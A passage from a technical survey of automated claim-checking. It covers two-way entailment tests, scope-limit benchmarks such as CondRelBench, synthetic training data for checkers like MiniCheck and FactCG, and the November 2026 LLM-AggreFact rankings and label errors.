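The ChaosNLI results give little reason to treat divided probabilities, such as 0.48 for entailment and 0.40 for neutral, as a sign that evidence limits a claim. Classifiers' probabilities matched the split among human annotators no better than equal probabilities for every label did. A more direct approach is to rewrite the claim. A checker could score the "some adults" and "all adults" versions separately, and treat support for "some" without support for "all" as a limit on scope.

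### Testing entailment in both directions

A three-label classifier can give more information if it scores each pair twice, once with the evidence as the premise and once with the claim. If the evidence entails the claim, the evidence supports it, whatever the reverse score. If only the claim entails the evidence, the claim goes further than the evidence. The table applies the test to "The drug lowered blood pressure in adults over 60".

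| Claim | Does the evidence entail the claim? | Does the claim entail the evidence? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowered blood pressure in adults over 60. | yes | yes | same content |
| The drug lowered blood pressure in adults. | no | yes | claim too broad |
| The drug lowered blood pressure in adults over 60 and prevented strokes. | no | yes | evidence covers only part |
| The drug lowered blood pressure in adults with diabetes. | no | no | looks unrelated |
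| The drug prevented strokes. | no | no | unrelated |

If one text entails another but not the reverse, the first makes the stronger statement, and it can be the one about the smaller group. A statement about "some adults over 60" is stronger than the same statement about "some adults", so evidence about some older adults supports a claim about some adults.

The test also depends on how much text counts as evidence. The full blood-pressure sentence includes the lack of effect in younger adults, which Claim C does not entail. On the general reading of Claim C, neither text then entails the other, so the pair looks unrelated. A checker therefore has to split the evidence into separate statements before running the reverse test. But a result of "claim too broad" means little if a statement is so short that it contains nothing of substance. For example, "The prevention of strokes by the drug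 surprised doctors" and many other claims entail "There was a drug".

### Six relations between biography claims

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the two-way test as a baseline in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*. They wanted to add facts from French, Chinese and Azerbaijani Wikipedia biographies of women to the shorter English versions. To find which facts were new, they compared pairs of claims and distinguished six relations. They built a test set with 100 pairs for each relation.

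MiniCheck, which returns only "supported" or "unsupported", can identify three of the relations between two claims when each is checked against the other. If each claim supports the other, they have the same content. If only one supports the other, the supporting claim has extra detail. If neither supports the other, MiniCheck can't distinguish whether each has extra detail, they contradict each other or they concern different facts. A DeBERTa-v3 classifier with the three NLI labels can also identify contradictions, but it can't distinguish overlapping claims that each have extra detail from claims about different facts, because both pairs can be neutral in both directions.

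In the table, one claim serves as the evidence and the other as the claim to check. Accuracies are percentages, and a dash marks a relation that the model's labels cannot identify.

| Relation in the test set | Equivalent in claim checking | MiniCheck 7B | DeBERTa-v3 | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same content | supports | 85 | 90 | 94 | 97 |
| Evidence has extra detail | supports | 82 | 86 | 88 | 88 |
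| Claim has extra detail | limits | 82 | 86 | 91 | 93 |
| Each has extra detail | limits | – | – | 85 | 85 |
| Incompatible | conflicts | – | 95 | 99 | 97 |
| Different facts | silent | – | – | 98 | 100 |

Qwen3.5 9B averaged 92.5% over the six relations, and GPT-5.1 averaged 93.3%. Both models read the two claims together and chose among all six labels. The classifiers were only a few points behind on most of the relations they could identify, so their main weakness in this test is their limited set of labels.

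A similarity score might help with the pairs that DeBERTa cannot separate. Song and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.84 for pairs in which each claim has detail the other lacks, and 0.36 for pairs about different facts. A checker could therefore label a pair "limits" if both directions are neutral and the two texts are very similar. But the averages don't show how much the two sets of scores overlap, and a checker could not use a similarity score to determine that "adults over 60" and "adults with diabetes" are different groups.

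MiniCheck and DeBERTa each score the same on both kinds of one-sided detail because the researchers made one set of pairs by swapping the claims in the other, and swapping the inputs of a two-way test only swaps its answers. A prompted model's accuracy can depend on the order of the claims. Gemma 3 12B was right on 78% of the pairs when the more detailed claim came first and on 15% of the same pairs when it came second. Qwen3 8B scored 79% and 95%, respectively. A checker that puts both texts in one prompt should therefore be tested in both orders.

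The accuracies were measured on unusually clear cases. Song and colleagues started with matching claims and added, removed or changed details such as times and places. GPT-5.1 then rewrote the resulting claims, which may have raised its own score because it was also one of the models tested. People corrected any pair that did not fit its intended label.

The scheme also treats hedges differently from entailment. It can count a hedge as extra detail, so "Some accounts say that she studied in Paris" would contain more detail than "She studied in Paris". For claim checking, the unhedged sentence makes the stronger claim, which the hedged sentence does not fully support. Hedges are rare in these biographies but common in scientific writing, so a checker for scientific claims could not use the six labels unchanged.

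### Five versions of each conditional claim

CondRelBench, which attaches a condition to each relation, tests limits on scope more directly. Anuyah and colleagues used a language model to help write five claims, called probes, for each relation, and removed faulty ones by hand. The relation (the drug, lowered, blood pressure | adults over 60) would give probes like these.

| Probe | Change | Example | Correct label |
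|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | contradict the relation | The drug raised blood pressure in adults over 60. | not supported |
| P2 | replace the condition | The drug lowered blood pressure in adults with diabetes. | not enough evidence |
| P3 | remove the condition | The drug lowered blood pressure. | not enough evidence |
| P4 | none | The drug lowered blood pressure in adults over 60. | supported |
| P5 | contradict the condition | The drug lowered blood pressure in adults under 60. | not supported |

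"Not supported" means "contradicted" here. The final set has 37,268 probes from template-based paragraphs, 6,961 from PubMed papers and 7,883 from Reddit posts.

The Overgeneralization Rate (OGR) is the share of probes with an altered condition that a model accepts as supported. If $a_k$ is the number of probes of type $k$ that the model accepts, and $N_k$ is the total number of that type, then

$$\text{OGR} = \frac{a_2 + a_3 + a_5}{N_2 + N_3 + N_5}$$

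The Scope Preservation Score (SPS) is the share of relations for which the model labels all five probes correctly. If $\hat{\mathbf{y}}_i$ and $\mathbf{y}_i$ are the lists of predicted and correct labels for relation $i$, and $N$ is the number of relations with a complete set of probes, then

$$\text{SPS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{\mathbf{y}}_i = \mathbf{y}_i]$$

A model whose only mistake is to accept every claim with the condition removed would have an accuracy of about 80%, an OGR of about one third and an SPS of 0. The SPS is strict even for good models. A model that classified 90% of probes correctly, with independent errors, would have an SPS of 59%.

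The table gives both measures as percentages. It covers prompted models, each with the prompt that gave its highest macro-F1, and models trained on probes from the template-based text.

| Model | OGR, template | OGR, PubMed | OGR, Reddit | SPS, template | SPS, PubMed | SPS, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, prompted | 29 | 36 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 14 | 30 | 12 | 24 | 20 | 20 |
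| Qwen2.5 32B, prompted | 9 | 31 | 13 | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| Phi-4-mini, prompted | 4 | 22 | 14 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Phi-4-mini, trained | 0 | 1 | 7 | 57 | 26 | 8 |
| BERT, trained | 0 | 1 | 1 | 95 | 65 | 14 |
| BioBERT, trained | 0 | 2 | 1 | 97 | 67 | 19 |
| PubMedBERT, trained | 0 | 1 | 1 | 97 | 77 | 21 |
| SciBERT, trained | 0 | 1 | 1 | 97 | 77 | 26 |

Llama 3.3 was the best prompted model by macro-F1, with 0.74 on the template-based text, 0.65 on PubMed and 0.70 on Reddit. Yet it labelled all five probes correctly for fewer than a quarter of the relations in each set. The main problem was claims with the condition removed. On PubMed, Llama accepted 92% of the original claims but correctly labelled only 53% of these altered ones. Kimi K2 accepted 93% of the originals and correctly labelled 15% of the altered claims. This weakness would have little effect on scores in a test set with few overgeneral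 claims.

Examples in the prompt could make overgeneralization worse. Adding one worked example raised Phi-4-mini's OGR on PubMed from 22% to 48%. The model accepted more of the original claims (95%, up from 77%) but also many more of the altered ones.

A low OGR is not enough, however, because a model that rejects every claim scores 0%. The encoders had very low rates on Reddit partly because they rejected most of the original claims. SciBERT accepted only 31% of them, and BERT accepted 17%. In an extreme case, Phi-4-mini's OGR on PubMed fell to 0.02% when its training data also included the extraction task, but it accepted only 2% of the original claims and had an SPS of 0.

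Models scored higher after training on the same kind of text they were tested on. PubMedBERT reached an SPS of 91% on PubMed after training on PubMed probes. The small encoders did best on biomedical text, but on Reddit, Phi-4-mini reached 65% after training on Reddit probes, compared with 44% for SciBERT.

The trained models had the advantage of learning how the benchmark assigns its labels, since their training probes had the same five types. The prompted models had only instructions and at most two examples. All four prompted models are also small or well behind the best models of late 2026, so their scores do not show how well the best models would do.

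Raw agreement between the two validators is a weak measure of human agreement on the underlying relations, because each validator accepted nearly every candidate. They agreed on 93% of the candidate relations from PubMed and 92% of those from Reddit, and Anuyah and colleagues discarded the rest. Two people who accepted candidates at random at the same rates would have agreed about 92% of the time in both sets. In an earlier, stricter check, two people independently marked the words of each relation. Their F1 score for complete relations was 0.92 on PubMed and 0.66 on Reddit, which suggests that conditional claims in informal posts are hard for people to identify too.

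### True evidence about something else

A claim with a replaced condition is hard to judge because the evidence is accurate and closely related but concerns another group. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem in question answering. It gave six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters a true statement about the wrong entity, time or place, such as a state's minimum wage in 2016 when the question was about 2015.

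When given only this statement, the models switched to the matching wrong answer on 29.3% of the questions they had answered correctly without any context. Adding a statement with the right scope cut the rate to 0.9%. The models could therefore usually choose the applicable evidence when they had both statements, but a search may return only the one with the wrong scope.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether the misleading statement applied to the question. On a sample of 200 questions, the models detected the mismatch 62.4% of the time, even though each statement specified its scope. When they detected it, they still chose the wrong answer on 20.3% of the questions. A separate check of scope would therefore miss many mismatches, and a model that detects a mismatch may not use that result in its verdict.

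### When a missing condition becomes a contradiction

When a condition is removed from a claim, Anuyah and colleagues label the claim "not enough evidence" because the text may still be compatible with the broader claim. If a trial enrolled only adults over 60, its results neither confirm nor rule out an effect in adults generally. Labeling the broader claim "contradicted" would treat missing information as evidence against it.

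The label "contradicted" is defensible if the text denies the relation outside the condition and the claim covers every case. The full blood-pressure sentence meets this test when Claim C is read as covering "all adults", and so does the benchmark's breast cancer finding, which held "only" for women with a BRCA1 mutation. One of the benchmark's template-based paragraphs describes a protein that amplifies a signal in one setting and suppresses it in another. "The protein amplifies the signal" would then be false as a universal claim, but the label under the benchmark's rule is still "not enough evidence".

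The label for a contradicted condition (P5) has the opposite weakness. The claim "The drug lowered blood pressure in adults under 60" conflicts with the full blood-pressure sentence. But if the evidence were only "The drug lowered blood pressure in adults over 60", it would contain no information about younger adults. Negating the condition produces a contradiction only if the text rules out the relation where the original condition doesn't hold.

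Sometimes a text rules something out by omission. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give the example of a search for a phrase in the titles of conference papers. If a complete index of the conference does not contain the phrase, the answer is "no". If the list holds only the top 20 search results, or covers only the main track, the answer is "unknown". The omission counts as evidence only if the list is complete for its own scope $S(E)$ and that scope contains everything the question $q$ asks about:

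$$S(q) \subseteq S(E)$$

The same condition applies to claims. Suppose a report states that it lists every group in which the drug worked, and the list contains only adults over 60. The report then contradicts Claim B, even though it doesn't mention younger adults. If the report lists only selected results, it gives no evidence about younger adults.

Language models often miss this distinction. Min, Edemacu and colleagues tested models from three families on 5,000 synthetic examples, arranged in pairs that shared a question and facts but differed in coverage. The models often recognised a complete list when the text only implied that it was complete, but they also tended to treat lists as complete when the text implied they were partial. Changing the prompt mostly replaced unjustified "no" answers with unnecessary "unknown" ones.

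These disputes affect macro-F1 and the SPS, which require the exact label, but not the OGR, which counts both "contradicted" and "not enough evidence" as declining to support the claim. The OGR is therefore the more dependable measure for a checker meant mainly to stop overgeneral claims, as long as it is reported with the share of original claims the checker accepts.

### Labels that make room for limits

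WiCE, a 2023 dataset for checking Wikipedia claims against the pages they cite, uses the labels "supported", "partially supported" and "not supported". The middle label suits a claim that combines lower blood pressure with stroke prevention, because the evidence supports only one part. It suits Claim C less well because no separate part of that claim lacks support, so annotators would have to treat an overly broad claim as partially supported. The "not supported" label covers both contradicted claims and claims the evidence never addresses, so it cannot distinguish Claim B from Claim D.

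AVeriTeC's "conflicting evidence" label fits the two trials that disagree, but not a single result that holds only under a certain condition. The "mixed evidence" label in the evidence-ledger study is broader. It covers both disagreement and partial support, and the study's agent usually failed to apply it where it belonged. Disagreement and partial support need different corrections, so a label that combines them would be of little use to a writer.

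SciHal 2025, a competition on errors in answers from a scientific research assistant, offered a coarse and a fine set of labels. The coarse set had "entailment", "unverifiable" and "contradiction". The fine set had eight:

- entailment
- unrelated and unverifiable
- related but unverifiable
- misrepresentation
- missing information
- numeric error
- entity error
- opposite meaning

The split between related and unrelated evidence helps separate a near miss from a failed search. But no label name clearly describes a claim that is too broad. An annotator might put both Claim C and Claim D under "related but unverifiable", since the evidence concerns the right drug in both cases.

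*Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that ranked first of nine on the coarse labels and second on the fine ones. It combined three trained encoders by majority vote and reached a weighted F1 of 0.60 on the coarse labels. (Weighted F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is.) A single DeBERTa-v3 classifier scored 0.57 with three labels and 0.50 with eight.

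The scores are low partly because the test consisted of claims on which a human expert and a language model had disagreed. Further experts then settled the labels, but Schopf and colleagues still found very similar claims with different labels. When a claim contained information that the reference lacked, annotators sometimes chose "unverifiable" and sometimes "contradiction", and gave nearly identical explanations for both.

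Annotators also accepted some claims whose general meaning was supported but which contained a minor unsupported detail. When the researchers told DeepSeek-R1 to split each claim into parts, it became stricter and rejected claims over a single unsupported detail, and its score fell from 0.49 to 0.44. A strict definition of support would count some of those rejections as correct, so the drop does not show that splitting made its judgments worse. Measuring accuracy on limited claims therefore requires a label set with a rule for small unsupported details.

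A graded scale avoids the need to choose a category. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from −1 (refuted) to 1 (supported) to rate claims, with up to three sentences of evidence for each. The dataset covers nearly 50,000 claims from the introductions of Wikipedia biographies and about 100,000 from the main text. GPT-4o mini rated all of them after the researchers adjusted its prompt using a smaller set of human ratings.

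For that smaller set, three of the researchers rated 160 claims, with two ratings per claim. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. A common rule of thumb is that even tentative conclusions need an alpha of at least 0.67. Adding GPT-4o mini's ratings raised alpha to 0.65, so the model agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with one another, which is a modest standard for a scale meant to capture fine differences.

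Most of the ratings also clustered near 1 or near 0. Walden and colleagues counted claims with scores of 0 or below as unsupported, which made up 19.3% of claims from the introductions and 26.5% of those from the main text. The scores may have clustered because the researchers had already split sentences into small claims, which leaves fewer cases of partial coverage. GPT-4o mini may also have avoided intermediate scores.

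A score in the middle does not identify the problem either. A score of 0.5 could mean that the evidence covers half of the claim, adds a condition or expresses doubt. A score of 0 could mean that the evidence never mentions the subject, or that one source supports the claim and another contradicts it equally strongly. An editor who receives 0.5 for Claim C still has to reread the evidence to find that the claim omits the words "over 60".

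## Checkers trained on errors in generated text

General NLI datasets contain few pairs like the ones a claim checker has to judge. MultiNLI premises average 22 words, while the source documents in the ten collections of mostly machine-written claims that *MiniCheck* brings together average between 100 and 1,841 words, depending on the collection. The errors also differ. Crowd workers asked to write contradictions for SNLI often changed the main point of the caption, whereas a language model often gets one detail wrong in an otherwise correct sentence.

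In one of *MiniCheck*'s examples, a generated summary of an interview says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the interview, the second speaker agrees with the airlines about weather but not about labour. Three of the four facts in the summary sentence have support. To find that the fourth lacks it, a checker must connect the remarks of two speakers.

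Training on large amounts of NLI data does little for such cases. T5-NLI-Mixed is an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 million NLI pairs. On short reasoning steps paired with documents of about 100 words, it reached a balanced accuracy of 87.2%, close to GPT-4's 87.8%. On interview summaries paired with transcripts of over 900 words, it scored 59.1%, while GPT-4 scored 71.4%. It also trailed GPT-4 by 11 points on another set with short documents, so document length isn't the only cause of the gap.

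Training on real errors in generated text improves a checker even without a larger network. Metry63, in *attest-grounding-large*, used RAGTruth, a collection of RAG outputs with unsupported passages marked by people. An off-the-shelf DeBERTa classifier detected unsupported content with an F1 of 0.64, while a classifier of the same size trained on about 112,000 RAGTruth sentences reached 0.75. Recall fell from 0.92 to 0.78 but precision rose from 0.49 to 0.73, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. The 500 test examples came from the same collection as the training sentences, which probably inflates the trained classifier's scores.

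### TRUE and AlignScore

In 2022, *TRUE* converted 11 datasets to a single two-way label, consistent or inconsistent, and compared 12 automatic methods on them. An entailment model trained on ANLI had an average AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.638 for word overlap. A method that turned the claim into questions and answered them from the source scored 0.807. Averaging the three best methods raised the AUROC to 0.860, so their mistakes were partly different. All three did worse when the source text was longer than 200 tokens. People wrote the claims in the two largest datasets, FEVER and VitaminC, so the comparison was only partly a test on generated text.

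For AlignScore, released in 2023, the developers tried to fix the training data by adding more kinds of it. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how they converted examples from seven tasks, including question answering, paraphrase detection and summarization, into about 4.7 million pairs of a context and a claim, then trained RoBERTa on them. AlignScore combines its scores in the same way as the simpler SummaC checker, but uses chunks of about 350 tokens instead of single source sentences.

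### How MiniCheck makes its training data

MiniCheck had no large collection of labelled language-model errors to train on, so it used GPT-4 to create one. The examples were designed to make a checker verify several facts in one claim and combine several sentences to verify each fact. Two procedures produced 7,000 examples each.

The first goes **from claim to document**, and starts with about 400 claims from Wikipedia.

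1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that conveys all of these sentences.
4. GPT-4 writes more documents, each without one of the sentences. A document becomes an unsupported example if the fact no longer follows from the other sentence and the remaining facts.
5. The developers pair every document with the full claim and with smaller claims made from some of its facts.

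One claim is that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. The generated document gives this capacity only indirectly, by reporting that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and that a renovation doubled that number. The different versions are labeled as follows.

| Document | Over 5,000 people were staying there | The capacity is 3,000 | Full claim |
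|---|---|---|---|
| complete | supported | supported | supported |
| without the doubling | supported | unsupported | unsupported |
| without the old capacity of 1,500 | supported | unsupported | unsupported |
| without the number of people | unsupported | supported | unsupported |

Removing one sentence from the document can change the full claim's label without changing its wording, so the kind of clues in SNLI and FEVER that reveal a label from the claim alone are of little use here. Step 4 needs its check because 53% of the shortened documents still supported the claim. The developers discarded these.

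The second procedure starts with about 300 news articles and generates claims from them, so that the checker is also trained on text that people wrote.

1. The developers divide an article into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence. They assume that the part supports its summary.
2. They split each summary into facts and recombine these into smaller claims, as before.
3. They delete the sentences of the part one at a time, and GPT-4 judges after each deletion whether every fact still follows.
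4. They pair each summary with the other two parts of the article, which may repeat some of its content, and GPT-4 judges those pairs too.

Suppose a passage in an article reads "The trial enrolled only adults over 60. The drug lowered blood pressure," and its summary is Claim A, "The drug lowered blood pressure in adults over 60." Deleting the first sentence of the passage makes Claim A unsupported. The same procedure might also produce the smaller claim "The drug lowered blood pressure" and label it supported by the full passage. That would train the checker to accept claims that drop a condition, which is the mistake in Claim C. Neither procedure deliberately generates overgeneral claims to train the checker against that mistake.

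Three of the researchers labelled 80 of the examples themselves and resolved their disagreements. The automatic labels matched the agreed labels for 80% of the first kind of example and 78% of the second, compared with 85% and 88% for a single annotator's labels. Many disputed cases depended on how much a reader may infer. For example, one claim was that a couple married in Spean Bridge, but the document mentions only that they lived there after the wedding.

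Asking GPT-4 to write supporting and non-supporting documents directly, or to insert errors into correct summaries, was a shorter procedure but worked badly. A model trained on the inserted errors did worse than chance on held-out examples from the claim-to-document procedure.

The best version of MiniCheck is a Flan-T5 network with 770 million parameters. It was trained on the 14,000 synthetic examples and on 21,000 ANLI pairs that earlier models had misclassified. In 2024 it nearly matched GPT-4 on the ten datasets. The table gives average balanced accuracy with a threshold fixed in advance and with one tuned for each dataset.

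| Checker | Training pairs | Fixed threshold | Tuned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed | 1,697,000 | 61.0% | 62.9% |
| SummaC, highest score | 371,000 | 67.9% | 70.4% |
| SummaC, learned weights | 381,000 | 62.1% | 71.3% |
| AlignScore | 4,700,000 | 70.4% | 72.2% |
| Flan-T5, ANLI pairs only | 21,000 | 59.9% | 69.1% |
| MiniCheck | 35,000 | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4 | none for this task | 75.3% | not tested |

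The synthetic examples raised Flan-T5's score by 14.8 points with a fixed threshold and by 6.0 with tuned thresholds. More than half of the gain therefore came from outputs that better fit the usual cutoff of 0.5, and the rest came from distinguishing supported claims from unsupported ones more accurately. Both improvements matter in practice because someone checking a new kind of text rarely has labelled examples for tuning.

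### Claims that depend on a chain of facts

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, suspected that MiniCheck's training claims were still too simple. They had GPT-4o turn each document into a graph linking pairs of entities by their relations, then counted how many connected links each supported claim used. Only 6% of MiniCheck's document-to-claim examples used three or more. In RAGTruth, the share was 16% for answers to questions, 21% for news summaries and 25% for descriptions of data. The comparison left out MiniCheck's claim-to-document examples, which have longer claims, so it may overstate the difference.

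FactCG's training data come partly from such graphs. A program selects a chain of three or four links, and GPT-4o writes a claim that mentions every entity in the chain. The original document supports this claim. GPT-4o then rewrites the document to remove one link, which makes the claim an unsupported example. For instance, a document might report that a drug blocks an enzyme, that the enzyme raises sodium levels and that sodium raises blood pressure. A claim that connects the drug to blood pressure through the enzyme and sodium loses its support if GPT-4o removes the enzyme's effect on sodium from the document. Lei and colleagues added examples by converting questions and answers from two public datasets of multi-step questions into claims.

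FactCG's labels follow from how the examples were made, with no language model judging them. Lei and colleagues see this as an advantage, because GPT-4o's mistakes as a judge can't limit the checker. But more than half of MiniCheck's shortened documents turned out to support the claim anyway, and FactCG has no equivalent check to catch a document that still states the removed link elsewhere. Asking for a relation to be removed wherever it occurs should fail less often than omitting one sentence, but it can still fail.

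With tuned thresholds, a DeBERTa network trained on MiniCheck's data averaged 74.1% across eleven datasets, and one trained on FactCG's additional data averaged 77.2%. GPT-4o averaged 75.9%. Lei and colleagues trained each network only once, so some of the difference between the two may be due to chance.

They also tested whether the checkers used the whole chain by taking supported WiCE claims that needed at least two sentences of evidence and deleting one of those sentences. A checker passed if it accepted the claim before the deletion and rejected it afterwards. The DeBERTa version of FactCG passed on 34% of the claims, compared with 27% for the DeBERTa version of MiniCheck. Training on missing links reduced the problem, but after the deletion FactCG still accepted 55% of the claims it had accepted before.

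### LLM-AggreFact

*MiniCheck*'s ten datasets became a public benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, whose maintainers later added RAGTruth as the eleventh. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, each example has a document, a claim, and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. The datasets exclude errors that researchers inserted on purpose. A system's score is the unweighted mean of its balanced accuracies on the eleven datasets, so WiCE, with 358 test claims, counts as much as RAGTruth, with 16,371.

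Several of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact originally had more than two labels. The maintainers kept "supported" for full support and merged everything else, including WiCE's "partially supported", into "unsupported", so a high score on the benchmark is no evidence that a checker can tell Claims B, C and D apart. The benchmark also contains few contradictions, so it would be a poor test of them even with finer labels.

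### The ranking in November 2026

By early 2025 the leading system was Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger successor to MiniCheck trained on data from Llama 3.1 405B. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* gives its score as 77.4%. In November 2026 decision models, which several companies had released that year, held the top five places. A decision model takes a question and a set of possible answers and returns a probability for each answer, without writing any text. Its output is similar to an entailment classifier's, but the user chooses the question and the answers, so the same model can also route customer requests or apply a content policy.

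The five are nimble-v4-max from Bespoke Labs (79.5%), Clef from Cloudflare (79.0%), Decider v1.2 from Perplexity (78.7%), Jev 1.13.0 from TypeSafe (78.7%) and d1-ultra from Liquid AI (78.5%). GauntletScore, the commercial checker built by Hobbs and Hinson, scored 79.51% on the same claims. It combines the answers of three models and is not itself a decision model. Its 95% confidence interval, 78.47% to 80.53%, includes the scores of all five decision models, so the order of these top scores means little.

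The table shows where the scores come from. The last two columns are balanced accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | What the claims are | Supported / unsupported | Five decision models | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 501 / 57 | 63.9–67.6 | 76.5 |
| AggreFact-XSum | one-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 285 / 273 | 75.5–78.6 | 75.0 |
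| TofuEval-MediaSum | summaries of interviews | 554 / 172 | 72.4–75.3 | 74.7 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | summaries of council meetings | 622 / 150 | 79.9–83.7 | 80.4 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences, with the pages they cite | 111 / 247 | 82.7–87.1 | 81.9 |
| REVEAL | steps in language models' reasoning | 400 / 1,310 | 89.0–91.6 | 90.6 |
| ClaimVerify | answers from AI search engines | 789 / 299 | 75.8–78.6 | 77.5 |
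| FactCheck-GPT | single facts from language models' answers | 376 / 1,190 | 77.0–80.8 | 80.9 |
| ExpertQA | answers to questions from experts | 2,971 / 731 | 59.0–60.6 | 60.0 |
| LFQA | long answers to everyday questions | 1,121 / 790 | 87.9–89.2 | 89.3 |
| RAGTruth | summaries, answers and descriptions of data | 15,102 / 1,269 | 87.0–90.5 | 87.8 |

GauntletScore's rank depends on AggreFact-CNN. Without that dataset, it would average 79.8%, below all five decision models, which would average between 79.9% and 80.6%. Its advantage comes from only 57 unsupported claims, and if it had caught one fewer of them, it would have lost its lead over nimble-v4-max.

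Older entailment checkers score well below this group. In Lei and colleagues' runs on the same eleven datasets, the simpler SummaC checker averaged 70.0% and AlignScore 72.5%, even with thresholds tuned for each dataset. The gap depends heavily on the text. On REVEAL, which has short documents and claims, SummaC scored 86.3%, within three points of the weakest of the five decision models, but on RAGTruth it scored 65.1%, about 22 points behind. Small checkers trained on synthetic errors remain more competitive. FactCG's DeBERTa version is listed at 70.1% on AggreFact-CNN, higher than any of the five.

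### How GauntletScore combines its readers

GauntletScore splits a claim into parts and sends typed questions about them to separate models, which Hobbs and Hinson call readers. Readers A and B are commercial decision models and see every claim. Reader C is a general-purpose frontier model, which the system consults unless A and B both find the claim supported with high confidence. A and B settled 20% of the claims without C and were right on 98.7% of those.

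A fixed Bayesian rule weighs the answers. It starts from even odds that the claim has support and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio $\lambda_i$ for each answer:

$$\frac{P(\text{supported})}{P(\text{unsupported})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \prod_i \lambda_i$$

A ratio above 1 favours support, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The rule limits the size of each ratio so that no single answer, however confident, can decide the verdict. Suppose two answers have ratios of 4 and a third has a ratio of 1/2. The odds of support are then 4 × 4 × 1/2, or 8 to 1, which is a probability of 0.89. These ratios are invented because Hobbs and Hinson keep the real ones secret.

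Three further rules affect the result:

- A contradiction counts only if two readers report it. In the example, a lone contradiction would drop out and the probability would rise to 0.94.
- The claim holds only if all its parts hold.
- If the readers still disagree, a weighted vote decides. A and B together overruled C on 175 claims and were right on 144 of them.

The combined system accepted 81.9% of supported claims and rejected 77.2% of unsupported ones, averaged over the datasets. Reader A alone accepted 89.1% and rejected 66.6%. Combining the readers therefore cut the average false-verification rate from 33% to 23% but increased false alarms.

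Most of the gain on long news articles comes from splitting the claim. Godbole and Jia (2025) point out in *Verify with Caution* that AggreFact-CNN treats a whole summary, 3.2 sentences on average, as one claim because nobody labelled its sentences separately. A model that judges the whole summary at once tends to accept a mostly correct summary with one wrong detail. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, compared with 21 for Reader A. It corrected Reader A on 15 claims in this dataset, and eight of those corrections depended on reading the summary sentence by sentence.

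The same strictness hurts the system on WiCE, where it accepted only 71% of the supported claims and Reader A accepted 88%. In a sample of its errors, it had mostly rejected fair paraphrases or failed to confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing. Every additional part gives it another chance to mark something as missing.

It is unclear whether the combination improves on its best reader. On a sample of 2,992 claims, Reader C scored 79.6% alone and the full system scored 80.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hobbs and Hinson own the company that sells GauntletScore, but they froze the system before the test, ran the test once and released every prediction, so others can recompute the score.

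### How far to trust the labels

The labels of all eleven datasets are public, so any of the leading models may have been trained on them. Some of the labels are also wrong.

ExpertQA's labels are the most suspect. GPT-4 scored 59.2% on the dataset in 2024, and the five decision models scored between 59.0% and 60.6% in November 2026. Over the same period, the best score on WiCE rose from 80.4% to 87.1%. Many of ExpertQA's labels probably cannot be predicted from the documents, since far better models have made almost no progress on it and still score only about ten points above guessing.

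Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for such labels in 1,749 examples from the eleven datasets and three others. Four language models judged every example. If a model disagreed with the label and three automatic judges approved its reasoning, two people reviewed the case. Of the 344 examples they reviewed, 117 had wrong labels, 159 were ambiguous and 68 were mistakes by the models. In one ambiguous case, the reader had to know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United, which the article didn't explain.

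The corrections were uneven, reducing the number of unsupported examples from 50 to 29 in ExpertQA and from 47 to 21 in AggreFact-CNN. If the number of unsupported summaries in the CNN test set fell by the same proportion, from 57 to about 25, GauntletScore's lead there would need recalculating. Seo and colleagues caution against applying their overall error rate of 16% to the full datasets, because they had filtered and balanced their sample.

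Correcting the labels also changed the ranking of nine models. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B fell from second place to fifth, although its macro-F1 rose from 73.4% to 81.2%, because the general language models gained more. OpenAI's o1, for example, rose from 72.7% to 85.4%. The method may have favoured the language models. Reviewers saw an example only if a language model's verdict differed from its label, so removing the ambiguous cases mostly removed cases that counted against language models. Seo and colleagues left the four models that flagged examples out of the ranking, but o3-mini was one of the four, and o1 probably gives many of the same verdicts.

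The older datasets in *TRUE* have similar faults. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, checked 160 examples from each of four of them and found wrong labels for 6% of PAWS, 8% of VitaminC, 17% of a set of news summaries and 21% of a set of dialogue responses. They too reviewed only the examples on which language models disagreed with the label, so they would have missed errors that people and models share.

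Even with perfect labels, two checkers with similar scores would not be interchangeable. Godbole and Jia compared Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which scored 77.4%, with GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 76.2%, on 14 datasets, counting the four parts of RAGTruth separately. On nine of the datasets, the two checkers both rejected fewer than 65% of the claims that at least one of them rejected. On ExpertQA they had the same balanced accuracy but made different errors. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, and the figures for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B were nearly the reverse.

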